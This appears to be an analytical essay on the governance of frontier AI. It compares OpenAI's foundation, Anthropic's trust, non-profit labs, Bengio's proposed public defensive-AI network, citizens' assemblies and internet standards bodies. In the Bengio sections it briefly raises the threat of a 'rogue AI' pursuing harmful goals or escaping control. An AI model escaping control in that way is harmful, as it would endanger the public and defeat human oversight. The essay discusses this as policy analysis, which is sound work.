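- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' returns.
- A safety committee of the foundation can demand precautions and halt a release.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, and within a year at least one other member of the foundation's board must also have no seat there.
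- OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

This gives the foundation a more explicit power to halt releases than the old charity had. However, almost all of the foundation's directors, including three of the four members of the safety committee, were also directors of the company when the plan took effect. The foundation still cannot distribute profits, but nearly all of its wealth is in OpenAI's shares, and it will receive more of them if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Withholding a profitable model would therefore reduce the money available for the foundation's charitable work, to which it has promised $25 billion.

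Musk sued OpenAI for $150 billion over its departure from its original form, and a federal jury rejected the claim in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). His early donations of roughly $40 million gave him a basis for suing that an ordinary citizen would not have had. The verdict left the October 2025 arrangement in place, and as of December 2026 OpenAI is still a private company under its foundation. The attorneys general remain the only outsiders with clear authority to make the foundation follow its mission.

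### Anthropic's trust

No charity controls Anthropic, but in 2023 it announced a five-member Long-Term Benefit Trust that would gradually gain the power to choose most of its directors. Anthropic says the trustees hold no equity and take no share of the profits, so they would lose no money if a delayed release lowered the share price. In this respect they are more independent than OpenAI's foundation. Like the foundation's directors, they choose their own successors.

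According to Kingston, a business ethics professor who follows the company, the trust's appointees did not outnumber the other directors until April 2026. One appointee resigned the next month. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), notes that the seat was still empty in early October. The vacancy left the trust without a working majority for several months, because its appointees held only three of the six occupied seats and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

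The seven founders' majority on most other matters comes from one special share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, this share also lets them fill the board seats that the trust does not. Selling more stock does not dilute it. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once the founders' joint holding company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

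The trust cannot halt a release itself. The prospectus gives it no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The charter that loops examined required Anthropic to give the trustees advance notice of certain actions, such as handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Trustees who objected would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them with new directors, who would then have to overrule management. OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release more quickly.

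Stockholders can also change the trust. Its legal designers explained in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a large enough majority of stockholders could amend it without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise over time. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 prospectus as meaning that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees have their own class of share, which carries votes on only a few matters.

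If Mowshowitz is right, the trust can restrain Anthropic's founders only when the staff do not side with them. At OpenAI, more than 90% of the staff sided with the chief executive. Anthropic's structure would turn such a revolt into a more orderly, formal procedure, but it would also make the trust least reliable in a serious conflict with the people it oversees.

Mowshowitz also sees the trust as serving good corporate governance more than AI safety. Its four current members are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. None has made a career in AI research, so they would depend heavily on Anthropic's staff to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

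### When guardians act

Critics of such arrangements usually fear that the guardians will do too little, because everyone they deal with wants the company to grow. The legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter think guardians may also do harm when they act. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they write that only one company had tried self-appointed guardians before OpenAI and Anthropic.

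When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, an independent board kept responsibility for the company's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Several American states sold their Unilever investments in protest, and Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local company, which continued the sales. The board had cost investors money and lost any say over sales in the territory. Fried and Reiter believe that the risk of such losses to investors explains why Anthropic gave them a "kill switch" to dismiss its trustees.

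One ice-cream company is weak evidence, but OpenAI's board had a similar experience in 2023, when it upset investors and ended up with less influence over Altman than before. Both boards could make decisions but depended on others to carry them out. A kill switch protects investors from a reckless board but also weakens a wise one, and investors have the most reason to use it when a safety decision would cost them a lot of money.

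### Research without a commercial arm

Some non-profits avoid this conflict by having no investors. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, established the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle in 2014. Because its OLMo models are fully open, other scientists can trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. In 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded the institute $152 million over five years to build open models for science. The full award equals about a day and a half of Anthropic's spending on compute and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

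EleutherAI started in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord and became a non-profit institute in 2023, with about twenty staff and support from technology companies. In 2022, using chips provided by a cloud company, it released GPT-NeoX-20B, then one of the largest language models that anyone could download. The model had about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3, which OpenAI had described almost two years earlier. EleutherAI has since had more influence through its tools than through the size of its models, and many developers use its benchmarking software. In 2025 it worked with the UK's AI Security Institute to show that removing dangerous biology from a small model's training data makes it much harder for users to teach the model that material later.

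Yoshua Bengio, who had proposed a network of non-profit laboratories in 2023, founded LawZero in Montreal in 2025 with about $30 million from donors. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend that much on compute and infrastructure in about seven hours. LawZero aims to build a "Scientist AI" that would estimate how likely statements are to be true without pursuing goals of its own. This system could check actions proposed by other developers' AI agents and block any likely to cause harm.

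These organisations can choose research that no customer would pay for, and their work can be useful even if it is well behind the frontier. None of them has any say over what the leading companies release. Even if LawZero's design works, those companies will decide whether to use it.

### The capital argument

OpenAI's leaders gave the need for capital as their reason for taking on investors. In general form, the argument has three premises:

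1. Frontier research costs tens of billions of dollars.
2. Donors do not supply that much.
3. Investors do, but they want control in return.

If all three are true, a non-profit must either fall behind or give up control.

Frontier AI development is expensive, but not all of the money goes to research. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first prospectus disclosed $417 billion of future leases for compute and infrastructure. Much of that capacity will serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, so a laboratory without customers could have kept up that year for well under $10 billion, although the cost has certainly risen since then.

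Donors have never given anything close to this. OpenAI received roughly an eighth of the $1 billion its founders had announced, and LawZero started with much less. But the AI companies have since created a new group of potential donors. Anthropic's seven founders own about 240 million ordinary shares each, by Lichtenberg's account, and have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. At the offering price of $83, the pledged shares are worth about $110 billion. Anthropic has also put about 5% of its shares, worth some $70 billion, into its own charitable fund. Together with the OpenAI Foundation's stake, these holdings could pay for a frontier laboratory for several years. The obstacle is that the donors' wealth consists of shares in the companies such a laboratory would compete with or try to slow down.

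The premise also leaves out other sources of money. A government could pay a non-profit to do the research, as governments do at several national laboratories. A non-profit can also sell services and borrow, as non-profit hospitals do. A non-profit with Anthropic's customers could nearly support itself, but it would first need money to cover years of losses like those that investors funded at Anthropic.

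The claim that investors want control looks wrong, at least in its simple form. Anthropic raised about $79 billion before fees by selling about 956 million new shares in November, and the buyers received almost no power over the company (Anthropic, 2026). Amazon and Google mostly hold non-voting shares. Existing investors had also been willing to give up influence. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* describes how the company asked them to approve the founders' special share. Anthropic is not unusual. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, which usually keeps most votes with insiders.

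Investors do seem to insist on an unlimited share of the profits. Those who put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in 2024 could ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. The Japanese investor SoftBank could reduce a $40 billion funding round to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. OpenAI removed the profit cap, and the investors accepted a foundation that appoints every director.

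Outside money is therefore compatible with formal control by a non-profit or a trust, but it is much harder to reconcile with a limit on profits. It also gives employees shares whose value they will want to protect. It is less clear whether outside money rules out a long pause. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its share sale. With the proceeds, it could cover operating expenses at the third-quarter rate for about three years without any revenue, if it could postpone the growth in its compute bills. Its directors could afford to stop for some time, provided that the founders and staff did not overrule the trust, which chose most of the directors.

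## Networks of non-profit laboratories under democratic control

Governments could fund non-profit laboratories directly, so the laboratories would not have to meet investors' demands or rely on scarce donations. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Yoshua Bengio (2023) proposed a network of such laboratories in several democracies, so that no single government or company could control it.

### Bengio's network

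In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, Bengio writes that even good regulation may not stop someone from creating a "rogue AI", a very capable system that pursues harmful goals, whether or not its makers intended this. As a "plan B", he proposes a network of labs whose only purpose would be to develop defensive AI that could counter such a system.

Each laboratory would be an independent non-profit. Governments would provide most of the money and help to deploy the defences, but they would not run the laboratories. The laboratories would share results with one another but keep many of them secret from everyone else, because an attacker who read about a defence could design around it. Their rules would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance. They would pass on any safe applications they discovered, such as in medicine, to universities or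 companies.

A multilateral umbrella body would coordinate the laboratories, set their safety and governance standards, and perhaps pool their computing power and some of their funding. Bengio wants to link the body to a global institution such as the United Nations, so that a few rich countries don't hold all the power. The network would conduct and coordinate research but have no authority over OpenAI or any other outside developer.

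Bengio's argument against giving this work to a company has three premises:

1. Investors expect growing revenue and market share.
2. A company that pursues these will hide its discoveries from rivals and neglect safe designs that sell badly, such as AI that cannot act on its own.
3. Defence against rogue AI needs shared discoveries and safe designs.

He concedes that a company could probably raise money faster. This matters more than he acknowledges, because he also wants defensive AI to be more capable than any rogue system. In 2023 he expected rogue systems to build on published research. Today the most capable systems belong to companies that publish little about them, and one of those systems could escape control. Matching Anthropic's 2025 research compute at each of five laboratories would have cost more than $20 billion that year. Several rich governments could afford this together,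 but none has offered to, and LawZero started with a tiny fraction of that sum.

Bengio argues against relying on a single government because it might be tempted to use AI against other countries or political opponents at home. He adds that a democracy can collapse, and that whoever took over would then control the most advanced AI in the world. He concludes that several democracies should negotiate the funding together and rule out such uses. These limits would be hard to enforce, because each laboratory has to be in some country, whose government has police and emergency powers. A government that seized its national laboratory would get the chips and everything the other laboratories had shared. Bengio replies that the other countries would still have comparable AI. That offers some protection, but less if the country is the United States, whose companies have far more compute than those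 of any other country.

Bengio opposes relying on a single laboratory because, he argues, any laboratory can fail, a failure is most dangerous when nobody else has equally capable AI, and independent teams make faster progress when they share results. But more laboratories also mean more chances of an accident. If each of five independent laboratories had a 2% chance per year of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. Bengio in effect accepts more frequent failures because he expects the other laboratories to contain them.

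This might work against a computer virus, but it is less convincing for an engineered pathogen, which could kill many people before even a very capable AI helped anyone produce a vaccine. Sharing also makes the laboratories less independent, since five teams that use the same method can all make the same mistake.

### Democratic control of secret research

Voters cannot judge research they are not allowed to see, but they don't need to see all of it. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that ordinary citizens can decide in advance which risks are acceptable and how far officials may go in an emergency, and can judge afterwards whether the officials stayed within those limits. It considers them poorly suited to diagnosing a technical failure, which requires speed and expertise and may involve information too dangerous to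 share.

Citizens would therefore not need to learn how any defence works to vote on the network's budget, its ban on seeking dominance and the conditions for stopping an experiment. Someone with access would then have to tell them whether the laboratories had complied.

Democratic oversight can fail, as it did with American intelligence agencies in 2013. In March of that year, Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the committee that oversees the agencies, asked the Director of National Intelligence in a public hearing whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. The director said no. Wyden knew this was false, but secrecy rules barred him from saying so, and the public learned the truth only when Edward Snowden leaked documents that June.

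One advantage of a network over a single secret laboratory is that scientists at the other laboratories would know many of the same secrets and could contradict a false report, provided they had the right to take their concerns to someone outside the network. Bengio doesn't describe such a right. Without it, scientists who all depended on the same governments for money might keep quiet.

### Who votes, and on what

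Bengio calls for democratic governance but does not specify an electorate. There are at least four candidates, and each already makes decisions somewhere.

| Who votes | Example | What they decided | Who had no vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member states | CERN's Council | In 1994, to build the Large Hadron Collider | Citizens, except through their governments |
| Contributors | Debian, a volunteer project that makes a free operating system | In 2022, to include some proprietary software in the standard installer | Most of the people who use Debian |
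| Users | Facebook from 2009 to 2012 | In 2009, to accept new terms of service | People affected by Facebook who did not use it |
| Citizens chosen by lot | Taiwan in 2024 | To recommend new rules on deepfake advertising | Everyone the lottery did not select |

Member states are the obvious choice to vote on the budget because they fund it, but they are a worse choice to enforce a ban on military use, since each would be judging its own conduct.

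Debian's roughly one thousand recognised developers are good judges of its technical agenda because they understand the software and do the work. Contributors to an AI laboratory would have to judge whether their own research was too dangerous to continue. The staff revolt at OpenAI in 2023 suggests that they might vote to continue if they also owned shares.

Facebook promised that a user vote would bind the company if at least 30% of active users took part. In December 2012, about 88% of voters opposed a set of changes, one of which abolished the voting system. Only about 670,000 of a billion users had voted, less than 0.1%, so Facebook made the changes anyway. An AI company could easily offer its users votes with a similar turnout requirement.

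Taiwan's government convened a citizens' assembly after scammers used AI-generated advertisements impersonating Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. According to *Cyber Ambassador Taiwan*, the website of the country's former digital minister Audrey Tang, officials sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers, thousands of people volunteered, and a lottery selected a group of 447 that matched the country's demographics. They met in 44 online rooms, and 85% supported measures that included making platforms liable for losses from unsolicited deepfakes. The legislature then passed a law. This is a good result for an assembly, but elected legislators made the binding decision.

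### BigScience

BigScience, which trained the language model BLOOM in 2021 and 2022, is the closest thing to a trial of a collectively run AI laboratory. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, started it with French researchers. The paper *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 1,200 people registered, and that the organisers could trace direct contributions to the published work from 365 of them. Most were volunteers.

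The participants formed 30 working groups on subjects from engineering to law, and the groups' chairs held a joint call every two weeks. Before making a decision, participants were supposed to answer the concerns of everyone it affected and everyone with relevant expertise, much as internet engineers do under rough consensus. They adopted an ethical charter by questionnaire because many were too busy to join the discussions.

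*BLOOM* (2022), the paper on the model, explains that the project began with a grant of computing time from GENCI, a French public agency, on the Jean Zay supercomputer near Paris. The grant was worth about €3 million. The supercomputer's schedule set the deadlines, so groups often had to work simultaneously on tasks that should have been done in sequence. When consensus took too long, Hugging Face often assigned its own resources to the problem. Akiki and colleagues think the project might not have achieved what it did without those resources. The company had no formal veto, but it had paid staff, while the other participants had other jobs.

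In July 2022, BigScience released BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that was trained on text in 46 human languages. Anyone could download it under a licence that forbade certain uses, such as giving medical advice. It is unclear who would have enforced these terms, since BigScience was not a legal entity.

BLOOM's technical results are now outdated. In English, it was roughly as good as OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020 and worse than the best company models of 2022. Its makers trained it on about 366 billion tokens, one-fortieth as many as the Swiss team used for Apertus three years later.

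The organised collaboration ended in May 2022 and never trained a larger successor. It produced at least 16 papers and several smaller projects, including BigCode, in which Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow developed models for programming. Only 24 participants answered a closing survey. Almost 70% of them said they would join a follow-up project, and many wanted firmer leadership and more money.

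BigScience is good evidence that volunteers can organise the training of a large model when a state provides the computer. It is much weaker evidence for Bengio's network, because anyone could join BigScience and read its documents, while the laboratories in Bengio's network would be secret. They would need background checks and paid staff, and would lose most of the people who made BigScience work.

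### Asking the public what a model should do

Companies have tried to involve the public without changing who owns or runs the laboratory. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a set of written principles, and the models learn to prefer answers that fit them. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked Americans to write such a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 adults submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers removed duplicates and statements they considered nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant, which left 275.

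Software then sorted the participants into two groups that tended to vote alike. To score a statement, the researchers multiplied the proportions of each group that agreed with it:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Suppose two-thirds of participants are in group A and the rest are in group B. If 97% of group A and 70% of group B agree with a statement, it scores 0.97 × 0.70 = 0.68, although 88% of all participants agree with it. If 86% of each group agree with another statement, it scores 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would enter the constitution.

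*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly answers the objection, because a large group cannot simply outvote a smaller one, but it does not protect a minority too small for the software to recognise as a group.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories they tested, and the two models were equally capable in language and mathematics. The researchers still made many of the important choices, including the 21 opening examples, the number of principles and their final wording. They also excluded people who had never heard of generative AI.

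Anthropic later added one principle from the trial, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it replaced that constitution with a new one. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits Anthropic staff, several Claude models and outside reviewers. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Hélène Landemore criticises the company for leaving out its millions of users after its own researchers had shown that public input could work. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review article, argues more broadly that such a thorough document seems to settle questions that should remain open to public debate.

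OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political or sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI's researchers and an AI model turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec, and the company decided internally which to adopt. It did not ask the participants whether the proposals reflected their views.

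Other companies have put more emphasis on discussion. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India read balanced briefings, questioned experts and talked in small groups about AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists six participating companies, including Meta and Microsoft. The participants, whose role was advisory, were wary of agents in medicine and finance but became more open to them if a user had to approve the final action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

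All these consultations were advisory, because the company could refuse the result. Local governments have held similar exercises on their own use of AI. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. An assembly has binding control only if its decision takes effect even when those running the laboratory object. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* proposes something closer to this, a council of 100 people who would study AI for three months and then select three constitutions from a pool. If the law required developers to use one of the three, the public would control an important part of a model's behaviour, though not whether a company trained the model.

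### Local stewards

The political scientist Allison Stanger wants communities to run their own AI systems. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, proposes a federation of local stewards such as libraries, unions and congregations. It would have four rules:

- Users must prove their identity to use dangerous capabilities, while the rest stay open to everyone.
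- Operators must be able to prove what their machines are running without reading what users do.
- No single company may control the system, whose local parts connect through open protocols.
- Users may take their accumulated history to another provider, as they can with a phone number.

A county historical society, for example, might run an AI system that answers questions about old deeds and newspapers and cites the box where each document is kept. A resident who found a misdated photograph could correct the archive. The system would have limited computing power and would shut down after three years unless the society's board renewed it.

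Stanger wants civil society to found the federation because universities depend on AI companies for computing and may hesitate to restrict them. She also rejects oversight that the industry designs for itself. Facebook's Oversight Board received more than $200 million, but Mark Zuckerberg rewrote the company's speech rules in January 2025 without consulting it.

She estimates that 100 to 150 founding institutions would cost $1–1.5 billion over three years, or about $10 million each. The full system would cost $50–75 billion over five years. The annual cost of $10–15 billion would roughly equal the current total spending of all American public libraries.

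This could be a good way to provide AI services, and the expiry date is a useful safeguard. But the stewards would do little or no frontier research. They would need models from somebody else, and if they used a model that anyone can download, an identity check at the library would not stop a criminal from running it at home. Stanger's claim that such practices already operate across Taiwan also goes too far. Her examples from Taiwan and from Bowling Green, Kentucky, are public consultations, not federations of AI systems. In Bowling Green, nearly 8,000 residents proposed and voted on ideas for the county's future.

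### Speed, expertise and outsiders

Collective decisions take time, and a dangerous experiment may need to be stopped before a vote can be held. It would help to let a duty officer halt an experiment immediately and require a vote to resume it. The experiment would then stay paused during any delay, although researchers at rival companies would carry on working.

Landemore suggests speeding up consultation by having chatbots interview hundreds of millions of people. This could produce a draft global constitution within months, which citizens' assemblies would later revise. She acknowledges that the chatbots could distort the answers, since *The Economist* compared 25 models with the World Values Survey and found that many reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's.

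Citizens' lack of expertise is a smaller problem for assemblies than critics often assume. In Taiwan, citizens' support for compulsory transparency about platforms' algorithms fell by 27.5 percentage points after they considered the trade-offs, so they evidently learned something. But whoever writes the briefings has great influence. Academics and non-profits checked the materials for the forum on AI agents. Only people with access could check briefings on secret research, and many of them would work for the laboratories.

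Open participation tends to favour people with time and strong opinions. Choosing participants by lottery reduces this problem but does not remove it, because people can decline. The organisers in Taiwan could choose only among those who had answered a text message. An assembly chosen by lot also disbands when its work is done, while companies continue to lobby. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* argues for a wider view of democracy that includes "contentious publics", groups that fight over policy. Unlike a temporary assembly, unions and campaign organisations can keep pressing a company after it ignores their advice.

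None of these arrangements gives much power to people outside the membership. Bengio's network would give people in non-democratic countries no vote, although a failure could harm them too. Its link to the United Nations would give them at most some influence over standards.

Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, propose a citizens' assembly that represents all of humanity and is independent of laboratories and governments. They believe that developers and governments would prefer to slow down together but race because they do not trust one another. Independent evaluators could verify that each was keeping its promise to slow down, and the assembly would give the arrangement credibility that neither the US nor the Chinese government could. If Landemore and Tang are right about what governments want, the proposal could help. However, it is doubtful that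 Chinese participants could speak freely, and no government would have to obey the assembly.

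## How internet standards bodies make decisions

Governments and companies do not have to follow internet standards, but nearly all of them follow the important ones. Researchers, not the bodies that write these standards, created the internet, mostly with public money.

The US Defense Department's research agency paid for the ARPANET, which linked its first two computers, at UCLA and the Stanford Research Institute, in 1969. A private contractor, Bolt, Beranek & Newman, built and ran the network, and universities did much of the research. In the mid-1980s the National Science Foundation began paying for a successor, NSFNET, to connect universities across the country. A consortium of Michigan universities ran its main lines with IBM and the telephone company MCI. According to CircleID's *The IETF Evolution* (2021), Congress sent $2.5 billion through the foundation to companies and universities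 in this period.

The agencies that paid for the networks also chose the technology the networks used. In January 1983, the Defense Department made every computer on the ARPANET switch to TCP/IP, the rules computers still use to exchange data over the internet. The National Science Foundation later required it on NSFNET.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) began in 1986 as a meeting of people who already worked on these networks. An early session at an Army laboratory drew 21 people from 15 organisations, which CircleID describes as defence contractors, universities and government agencies. The IETF therefore started with a working technology that taxpayers had already funded, and it has never funded research on a similar scale itself.

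### From draft to standard

Anyone can join an IETF mailing list and post a proposal, called an Internet-Draft. Most participants are company engineers, but by custom they speak for themselves and argue on technical merit, as David Kristol, a co-author of the web cookie standard, explains in *HTTP Cookies*.

Google began developing QUIC, a faster way to carry web pages, in 2012 and soon used it between its own browser and its own servers. In 2015 its engineers posted the design as a draft. The IETF formed a working group the next year, and Google could no longer decide the design alone. The group replaced Google's encryption with the IETF's own standard. It also argued at length over one bit that would let network operators measure delays, which some participants considered a threat to privacy. The final version makes the bit optional. Software that uses it must switch it off for about one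 connection in 16, so that people who never use it do not stand out.

When a working group's chairs think a draft is ready, they issue a "last call" for remaining objections. The draft then goes to the steering group, about fifteen people who oversee the IETF's technical work. The steering group issues another last call, this time to the whole organisation, and any of its members can hold up the draft until its authors deal with a specific concern. After approval, editors publish the document as a numbered RFC ("Request for Comments") and never alter it, so any correction needs a new RFC. QUIC became RFC 9000 in May 2021, after 35 versions.

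A participant who thinks a working group ignored a technical problem can appeal to the group's chairs, then to the steering group member responsible for it, then to the full steering group, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board, a committee of senior engineers. The trustees of the Internet Society, the non-profit that supports the IETF, hear only complaints that the procedures themselves are unfair.

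The median time from an IETF document's first draft to its publication rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 days in 2020, according to McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021) in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*. Documents went through more revisions over that period but did not get longer.

### Rough consensus

IETF working groups decide by rough consensus, which means that participants must answer objections rather than count votes. Voting would be difficult anyway, because the IETF has no members and so no list of eligible voters.

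*On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) illustrates the rule with a hypothetical working group of more than a hundred people who broadly agree on a new protocol. Five of them object that it will congest the network because it cannot slow down when traffic is heavy, and nobody replies. The chair issues a last call, and a hundred people write that the document is ready. The group still has no consensus, because nobody has answered the objection. If the others had examined the problem and explained why a fix was not worthwhile, the chair could have declared rough consensus even with all five still opposed.

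The rule can also favour five people over a hundred. In Resnick's other example, the experts consider and reject an engineer's algorithm, and the engineer then gets a hundred people, mostly colleagues, to write in support of it, including some from the sales department. The chair asks each of them for new information and may ignore them if none replies. This gives the IETF some protection against a company that can afford to send the most people.

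At meetings, chairs sometimes ask supporters of each option to hum. They use the loudness to decide where to start the discussion, not to settle the outcome. Giving up from exhaustion doesn't count as agreement, and neither does "horse-trading", in which two sides drop their objections to each other's proposals and the group adopts both.

Rough consensus gives chairs wide discretion, since they judge whether an answer is good enough. It also works much better for questions that engineering can settle, such as whether a protocol congests a network, than for questions such as whose patents everyone should pay for. An IETF group working on video calls in web browsers spent years trying to choose one compression format that every browser must support. Google wanted its own royalty-free format, while Cisco and Ericsson wanted one that required patent licences. At one point the chairs suggested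 a vote. In November 2014, five months after Resnick's paper, the group told browser makers to support both formats, which looks very much like the horse-trading he had condemned.

### Choosing leaders by lottery

The steering group appoints the chairs, so it matters how the group itself is chosen. Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood set out the procedure in *IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process*. Each year a lottery picks ten voting members of a nominating committee from a pool of volunteers. Volunteers once had to have attended three of the last five meetings, but newer rules also admit people who have recently led a working group or written at least two RFCs. No more than two of the ten may have the same main employer.

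The committee interviews candidates in confidence, and candidates may not campaign. It picks one person for each vacancy. About half of the seats on the steering group and the architecture board come up for selection each year. The architecture board must confirm the choices for the steering group, and the Internet Society's trustees must confirm those for the architecture board.

The chair of the committee takes random numbers from public lotteries, so anyone can check the draw. The numbers for July 2026 came from lotteries in New Zealand, the United States, Europe and Western Australia, according to IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 10/10 Volunteers* (2026). Four of the first ten names drawn from the 168 volunteers worked for the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. The per-employer limit cut this to two, and the chair filled the other places from further down the list. Even so, six of the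 ten final members work for makers of network equipment: two for Huawei and one each for Cisco, Ericsson, Nokia and ZTE. The committee is to fill seven seats on the steering group and six on the architecture board, according to IETF's *NomCom 2026–2027* (2026).

The limit therefore stops one company from controlling the committee but does little to stop an industry from dominating it. Members are drawn by lottery, so the committee tends to reflect the pool of volunteers. The IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Announcement of Eligible Volunteers* (2025) lists 192 people, 94 of whom worked for six companies: Huawei (30), Cisco (20), Nokia (15), Juniper (12), China Mobile (9) and ZTE (8).

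### How much large companies dominate

Authorship is less concentrated than the volunteer pool, but it too is becoming more concentrated. McQuistin and colleagues found that the ten leading affiliations accounted for 35.4% of RFC authors in 2020, up from 25.6% in 2001. Cisco had about 12%, Huawei 7.1% and Google 3.8%. Academics' share also grew, from 8.1% to 13.6%. North Americans' share fell from 75% to 44%, mostly because more Europeans and Asians took part. There were still very few African or South American authors.

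These companies' dominance is probably less harmful than it looks, because they compete with one another and rough consensus is not decided by counting supporters. They still have much of the power to set the agenda, since writing a standard takes years of skilled work and little gets written unless an employer pays for it.

The members of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for web pages, are organisations. Each pays a membership fee and has one vote, although the consortium tries to decide by consensus. *Who shapes Web standards?* (2025) counted the representatives each organisation sent to W3C groups and found that Google sent far more than any other. It measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 if all organisations have the same number of representatives and close to 1 if one has nearly all of them. The index was 0.68 for the W3C's chartered groups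 and 0.44 for the others, perhaps because the fee favours large organisations.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) gives each member one vote, but its decisions can still divide members. In 2017 they voted 108 to 57 to approve a standard that lets browsers play copy-protected video. Digital-rights campaigners feared that it would expose security researchers to lawsuits, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a leading opponent, resigned from the consortium after the vote.

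### Why companies comply

The IETF has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone. Companies follow its main standards because a product that doesn't implement them cannot exchange data with products that do. For example, a phone that didn't use TCP/IP could not open a web page.

This pressure can be stronger than a government order. In 1990 the US government began requiring federal agencies to buy equipment that worked with a rival set of standards developed by official international bodies. Agencies kept buying TCP/IP equipment because the people they wanted to reach used it, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995.

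But the pressure applies only to the parts of a standard that a product needs to connect. The IETF's 1997 standard for cookies, the small files that let websites recognise a returning visitor, required browsers to block third-party cookies by default. Advertisers use these cookies to follow people from one site to another. Netscape and Microsoft ignored the requirement, and their browsers still worked.

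The IETF also cannot stop work it disapproves of and can only withhold its help and endorsement. In 2000 it decided not to consider wiretapping requirements when writing standards. Governments still required network operators to allow wiretaps, and in 2004 Cisco published its own design for wiretaps.

Companies with enough users can even take over a standard by developing it outside the standards body. Apple, Mozilla and Opera disliked the W3C's plans for HTML, the language of web pages, and in 2004 they set up a group to develop it themselves. Google and Microsoft later joined. Because these companies made the browsers, their version became the one used in practice, and in 2019 the W3C agreed to stop publishing a competing standard.

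### ICANN and the root

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) controls a bottleneck. A computer looking for a site under .org may first have to get the location of the .org directory from a "root" server. ICANN maintains the list of endings that the root servers use, and an ending missing from the list works for almost no one. ICANN also coordinates the distribution of the numerical addresses that computers use to find each other.

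Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, did much of this job for years under Defense Department research contracts. In 1998 the Clinton administration backed a private replacement, and ICANN began work as a Californian non-profit under contract to the Commerce Department. The department also had to approve every change to the root.

The US government planned to give up control by September 2000 but did not do so until October 2016. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, describes the delay in a speech published by the Internet Governance Project (2024). ICANN was in turmoil for more than a decade, and in 2002 its own president called the experiment a failure and asked governments to rescue it. Other countries objected to American control. In 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks about US surveillance made that control much harder to defend, and the next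 year the Commerce Department announced that it would give it up.

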